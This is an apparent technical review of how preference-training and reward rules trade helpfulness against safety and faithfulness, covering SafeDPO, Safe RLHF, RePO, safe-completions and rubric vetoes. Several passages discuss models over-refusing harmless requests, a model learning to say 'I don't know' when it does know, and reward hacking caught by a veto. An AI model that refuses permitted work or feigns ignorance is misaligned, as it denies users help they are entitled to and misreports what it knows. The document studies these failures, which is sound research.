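Crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels in BeaverTails. If their mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, each worker is wrong about 10% of the time. Suppose one such worker labels 10,000 pairs in which every answer is safe. SafeDPO would needlessly swap about 900 of them, drop another 100, and add a margin to 900 of the pairs it kept.

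Labelling mistakes do more damage when they cluster on one kind of request. Suppose annotators always prefer a full answer to a refusal when a harmless request looks dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If the safety labels wrongly mark some of the full answers as unsafe, SafeDPO swaps those pairs. Without a margin, the model would come to favour refusals once the labels were wrong on more than half of the full answers. With a margin of 10, a third is enough. This is because, when the model is undecided, the swapped pairs push it towards refusing at almost full strength, while the correctly labelled pairs, which contain two safe answers, push it towards answering at half strength. The proof that the margin leaves the best solution unchanged doesn't cover this case, because it assumes correct labels.

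Kim and colleagues' main evaluator would not easily reveal such mistakes. According to Liang and colleagues, it was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF too, so it may have learned the same errors. XSTest and the human ratings are better checks.

One reply is to collect more labels. A majority vote among three workers would cut the 900 needless swaps to about 270 if their mistakes were independent. A developer could also swap only the pairs with clear safety labels and drop the doubtful ones. A more basic reply is that the method is meant to give safety this much authority. For instructions that could get people killed, some needless refusals may be acceptable. That argument is much weaker for a mildly rude joke, but a yes-or-no label does not distinguish between the two.

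#### A single score after all

The rule applies only to the training pairs, and the trained model has no separate step that checks safety before helpfulness. It has learned one implicit score with shared parameters, and on a new prompt it relies on whatever features went with winning answers in training. If refusals usually won when a prompt contained words like "kill", the model may refuse a question about a video game. The 12.4% over-refusal rate fits this explanation, as does the finding that the cost model still judged 3% of SafeDPO's answers unsafe, although no training pair rewarded an answer labelled unsafe.

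Dropping pairs makes the model depend more on generalisation. If both answers to a prompt were unsafe, the prompt disappears from the data, and these may be the prompts where the model most needs training. A developer could write a refusal for each such prompt and pair it with one of the unsafe answers.

Generalisation also explains much of the method's success. SafeDPO gave safe answers to all 200 unsafe requests in XSTest, which it wasn't trained on.

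### Honesty and faithfulness

The experiments with SafeDPO, DPO-safe-first, bi-factorial preference optimization and BSO all put safety first. Zhang and colleagues say their method isn't specific to harmlessness and could handle other conflicting goals, given suitable labels. Of the training experiments described earlier, *FLAME* comes closest to a test of putting truthfulness first. Lin and colleagues added pairs ranked by factuality alone but didn't let factuality overrule the other labels.

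Faithfulness has no obvious yes-or-no label. A developer could call a summary unfaithful if it contains one unsupported sentence. This works well in the flood-barrier example, where A fails, B passes, and the rule swaps the pair, but it works badly for long answers. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 82% of the time, but one with 40 claims only 45% of the time, so the rule would favour short answers. The biographies that Llama 2 7B wrote from memory in the *FLAME* pilot study contained 22 errors on average, so the rule would drop nearly every pair.

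A developer could count errors, or set a limit on the share of unsupported claims. Counting errors again favours short answers. Under a limit on the share, an invented cause of death counts the same as a wrong middle name, unless someone also rates how serious each error is. Those finer ratings bring back the problems of noise and thresholds.

Honesty is also hard to label because raters can't see what the model believes. "I don't know" is its equivalent of a refusal. It contains no false claim about the world, so under a rule that puts truthfulness first it would beat any answer with a mistake in it, and a model trained on enough of those pairs could learn to say it even when it does know. Anyone who relabels pairs this way should therefore include questions the model can answer and count how often it declines to answer them.

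## Reward rules that limit trade-offs during training

SafeDPO and similar methods settle conflicts between values by editing the preference pairs before training starts. With reinforcement learning, a developer can instead train a separate scorer for each value, have the scorers grade every new answer the model writes, and combine the grades into one reward. The rule for combining the grades determines when a higher grade on one value can make up for a lower grade on another.

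Developers have tried several alternatives to a weighted sum since 2023, but most of them only make a serious loss harder to offset.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta's report on its open chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes an early alternative. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and combined their scores, which run from 0 to 1, with a switch:

reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

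reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then converted the result to a log-odds scale, rescaled it and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so it can't make up for a loss of safety, and a curt refusal can score higher than a useful answer that is almost as safe. On other prompts, the reward is the safety score if that score is below the threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.95 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Raising its safety score from 0.16 to 0.99 doesn't increase the reward. An unsafe answer with a reward of 0.14 still ranks above a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

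On Meta's safety test set, 11% of the answers the threshold flagged were safe, and it missed 45% of the unsafe ones (precision 0.89, recall 0.55). If the prompt is untagged, a missed answer is scored only on helpfulness. Meta doesn't seem to have published a comparison between the switch and a weighted sum.

### Safe RLHF's limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* treats safety as a limit. It trains a reward model R on helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on harmlessness rankings, where a higher cost means more harm. The cost model also learns from yes-or-no safety labels, which set the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at a cost of 0.

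Workers agreed with each other more often on these separate labels than on a single combined one. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the combined ones.

Ideally, the model would be as helpful as possible while every answer had a cost of 0 or less. The researchers considered that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. During training, the model maximises

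R − λ · C

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

At any moment this is still a weighted sum. If λ is 2, an answer with a cost of 3 loses 6 points, and a helpfulness lead of 7 outweighs that. In theory, λ settles at one value, and a developer who knew that value in advance could have used it as a fixed weight. The researchers tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones improved the model less than the adjustable weight did. A weight between those they tested might have done better.

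After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08%, and also found the model more helpful. The combining rule doesn't explain all of this improvement, because from the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous version. They also trained a model on the first round's answers with one overall label per pair. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. This is fairly direct evidence that a combined label loses information about safety, though the two models also differed in their reward rule.

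Judging by Kim and colleagues' XSTest results, the cost in over-refusal is modest.

### Safety compensation

A limit on average harm lets very safe answers to some prompts offset unsafe answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

Suppose a model answers two prompts. Its extremely cautious answer to the first has a cost of −10, and its answer to the second, which gives instructions for a burglary, has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, below the limit of 0, so λ falls and training puts more weight on helpfulness. The burglary instructions could get worse, up to a cost of +10, before the average reached the limit.

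The remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the harm above zero:

R − λ · max(C, 0)

The two answers now count as 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5, and training keeps penalizing the burglary instructions until they are safe. Extra caution on the other prompt earns no reward.

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, λ never falls during training. Peng and colleagues prove that the method enforces the limit on every answer if λ can grow indefinitely. In practice, they capped λ at 15 for one model and 80 for another, so extra helpfulness can still make up for some harm. With the settings for the first model, one point of harm outweighs 150 points of helpfulness. But an answer that barely exceeds the limit, with a cost of 0.01, needs a helpfulness lead of only 1.5 to score higher overall.

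#### Results of the per-prompt penalty

To test whether safe answers offset unsafe ones in practice, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which the starting model's average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit brought no further improvement in safety. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with a few out of 128 under RePO.

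The table gives their main results. The cost model and GPT-4o judged answers to mostly different prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
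| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest example of safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in an average. Its average cost is well within the limit, yet 23% of its answers are unsafe.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of counting only positive costs, although the researchers say it does. For Alpaca-7B they downloaded a finished Safe RLHF model, and for Llama they used different learning rates for the two methods. The reward and cost models used in training were also used for much of the evaluation, although GPT-4o also rated RePO as safer. None of the test sets was designed to measure over-refusal, so the helpfulness scores don't show how the models respond to harmless requests that look dangerous.

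### High-confidence constraints

A developer who measures average cost on a limited sample of answers can also be wrong about the average itself. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with two precautions. During training, they tighten the limit:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ limit

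K depends on the sample sizes and on how confident the developer wants to be. After training, the model answers prompts reserved for a safety test. The developer accepts the model only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise, the procedure returns "No Solution Found".

A model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is guaranteed to have at most a δ chance of being accepted, where the developer chooses δ. The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't rule out safety compensation. Suppose half of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and the other half +5, as in the burglary example. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the average is about −2.35, so the model passes even though half of its answers are unsafe.

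The training constraint is stricter because it penalises variation. With batches of 64 answers and the researchers' other settings, the constraint's left-hand side would be about +2.7, and training would push the model to change. The penalty helps against compensation, but it also applies to harmless variation, such as some safe answers being much safer than others.

Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the yes-or-no labels that Safe RLHF uses. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so the limit of 0 need not match the boundary between safe and unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

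In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the procedure never accepted a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would pass without a failure about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. In a separate test with one run at each of five limits, Safe RLHF stayed within the three loosest limits but exceeded the two strictest, while the new method stayed within all five.

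GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts from versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained with the two methods. The high-confidence model won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. Stricter training therefore didn't make this model less helpful overall, but the sample is small.

### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

OpenAI used a simpler formula when it trained GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, one reward model grades safety s and another grades helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

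r = h · s

An answer with a severe violation gets s = 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. Answers with minor or borderline violations get intermediate values of s, so the product still lets helpfulness trade off against the violation.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe violation, fully helpful | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Borderline, fully helpful | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
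| Nearly compliant, half as helpful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Fully compliant, with useful alternatives | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The borderline answer scores higher than the nearly compliant one, 0.50 to 0.45. In general, doubling helpfulness makes up for halving safety. Squaring the safety grade would reverse the ranking (0.25 to 0.41), but a larger gain in helpfulness could still offset the loss in safety.

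The last row shows how OpenAI reduces the incentive to make this trade. Its helpfulness grade also rewards indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative, so a model that would score low for a bare refusal can score high without breaking the policy.

#### Tests against refusal training

OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture and the same non-safety training data. One used safe-completion training, and the other used an older method that focused on when to refuse. OpenAI then graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two models were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

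The safe-completion model's safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Human reviewers gave a more independent view on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, because they didn't see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

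On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that looked dangerous, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. This suggests that the method doesn't increase over-refusal, at least in biology.

The experiment can't show whether multiplication works better than a weighted sum, because the two models also learned from different example answers and only one received credit for offering safe alternatives. Yuan and colleagues also report that GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than its predecessor o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but those models differ in many other ways.

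### Log-sigmoid and Inada transformations

A year earlier, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had derived a closely related rule from probability theory. They call an answer good on a value if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want the model to produce answers that are good on every value. Their reward is

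log σ(h − h₀) + log σ(s − s₀)

where h and s are now raw Bradley–Terry scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and h₀ and s₀ are the reference answer's scores. Each σ is the chance that the answer beats the reference on that value. Adding the logs is the same as multiplying the chances and taking the log of the result, which gives the chance of being good on both values if the two judgements are independent.

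Their example compares a balanced answer with a lopsided one.

| | Beats reference on helpfulness | Beats reference on harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 99% | 45% | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The balanced and lopsided answers tie on raw scores, but when the reward uses the logs of the scores, training with moderate optimisation increases the probability of the balanced answer relative to the lopsided one by a factor of about 1.8.

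The transformed terms can't rise above 0, so improving a value that is already good adds little to the score. An answer that matches the reference on helpfulness can gain at most 0.69 by becoming more helpful. Greater helpfulness can still make up for lower harmlessness when the safer answer is very unhelpful. Suppose a refusal is certain to beat the reference on harmlessness but has a 1% chance of beating it on helpfulness. An answer that is certain to beat the reference on helpfulness and has a 2% chance of beating it on harmlessness will score higher.

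Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with helpfulness and harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both values. The transformed rewards succeeded more often than the best weighted sum, whether the researchers used reinforcement learning or picked the highest-scoring of several answers. In separate tests on one value at a time, the transformation also reduced formulaic habits, such as telling users to see a doctor or therapist. This suggests that the model became less needlessly cautious, although the researchers didn't measure over-refusal directly.

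#### A steeper penalty below a threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow an idea from economics. Under the Inada conditions, the first piece of bread is enormously valuable to someone who has none, and each further piece is worth less. Their best version transforms the harmlessness score s and leaves helpfulness alone:

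reward = h + log(s + 1), if s is above 0

reward = h + 2s, if s is 0 or below

Below the threshold, the penalty is linear, with a slope of 2, so it stays finite even for the lowest scores, despite the formula's name. An answer with a harmlessness score of −3 loses 6 points instead of 3, and a helpfulness lead of 7 still outweighs the loss. Since the helpfulness score has no upper limit, the rule is fully compensatory, meaning that enough helpfulness can offset any harmlessness penalty.

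The threshold of 0 is also questionable, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. When Wang and colleagues replaced their prompt-specific references with 0, their transformation performed worse than the raw scores did.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, and had a larger model compare its answers with those of a version trained on the plain sum h + s. The win rates in the table exclude ties.

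| Slope below 0 | Log above 0 | Harmlessness wins | Ties | Helpfulness wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| 1 | Yes | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| 2 | No | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The best version was more harmless and about as helpful. The version with a log and a slope of 1 became so evasive that it almost never won on helpfulness. This is odd, because that formula penalises harm no more than the plain sum does and gives less credit for extra harmlessness. Results may vary a lot between training runs, in which case the 75% figure is uncertain too.

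The comparison model was also easy to beat. For example, when a user asked for ideas about what makes up a culture, its answer included a disclaimer that it was not a doctor and could not give medical advice.

### Rubrics with a veto

A newer kind of reward uses a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. An LLM judge marks which criteria an answer meets. In the usual formula, which *MetaRubric* (2026) uses, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, shifted and rescaled. Suppose faithfulness has weight 3 and five style criteria have weight 1 each. An unfaithful answer that meets all the style criteria has a total of 5, while a faithful one that meets only one style criterion has a total of 4.

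*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the ordinary check for a correct answer as a rubric with a single criterion. With only one criterion, nothing can offset a failure. When a developer adds more criteria, success on one can offset failure on another, and a veto is one way to prevent this.

Some rules prevent trade-offs only within part of the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups the criteria into dimensions and gives credit for a dimension only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric method for the safety of AI agents, an agent that breaks a strict rule gets a penalty score for the whole dimension. Both methods then combine the dimension scores by weight, so good results on one dimension can still make up for a violation on another.

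*CARE* (2026) applies the veto to the entire rubric score, multiplying it by 1 if the answer passes every check for reward hacking and by 0 if it fails any. If rubric scores are never negative, a vetoed answer can't score higher than one that passes, whatever its other qualities.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do the same for questions about images. They divide the criteria into essential and additional ones, because in a plain sum the additional criteria could offset failure on an essential one. They set the reward to 0 if the answer fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two of them, or has faults of form such as endless repetition.

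A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the rubric method had a higher average score over 15 benchmarks than a comparison model rewarded only for correct final answers. This was true for all three training datasets, where the average rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains reflect the whole method, which adds detailed criteria and stricter checking as well as the veto.

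#### What a veto costs

Under a veto, one mistake can decide the result, as with SafeDPO's safety labels. Yu and colleagues report that their judge grades 95.0% of individual criteria correctly. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent, about 14% of perfect answers with three essential criteria will lose their entire reward.

A veto can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Yu and colleagues use GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers in a group trigger a veto, they all get 0 and the model can't learn which was least bad. This is most likely on the prompts where the model most needs to improve. SafeDPO has a similar problem because it drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe. OpenAI's graded safety score partly avoids this by giving minor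 violations some credit.

All-or-nothing credit within a dimension has a milder version of this drawback. If a dimension has three criteria and the model independently meets each of the first two half the time, meeting the third earns credit only a quarter of the time.

### Honesty and faithfulness

Most of these experiments are about safety. The main tests of Safe RLHF, RePO, high-confidence constraints, safe-completions and the two transformations measured helpfulness along with either harmlessness or compliance with a safety policy. Yu and colleagues tested whether answers about images and documents were correct, which is closer to faithfulness.

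*V-Rubrics* (2026) directly rewards answers for being faithful to an image. If the judge confirms that an answer has a fault listed in the rubric, the answer loses its credit for the final result and the positive criteria. The judge reads the answer and the criterion but doesn't see the image, so it depends on the rubric describing the image correctly. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of a veto on honesty or on the faithfulness of written summaries.

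The flood-barrier summaries show how much the choice of rule could matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, summary A scores 1.0 for helpfulness but only 0.5 for faithfulness, because it includes an invented sentence about the budget. Summary B scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for faithfulness. The table shows the results of applying three of the rules to these scores, with faithfulness in place of safety.

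| Rule | Summary A | Summary B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's switch, untagged prompt | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Veto on any unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.5 | B |

A limit on average unfaithfulness could allow A too, provided that enough of the model's other summaries were faithful.

If the scorer misses the budget sentence, A wins under all three rules.
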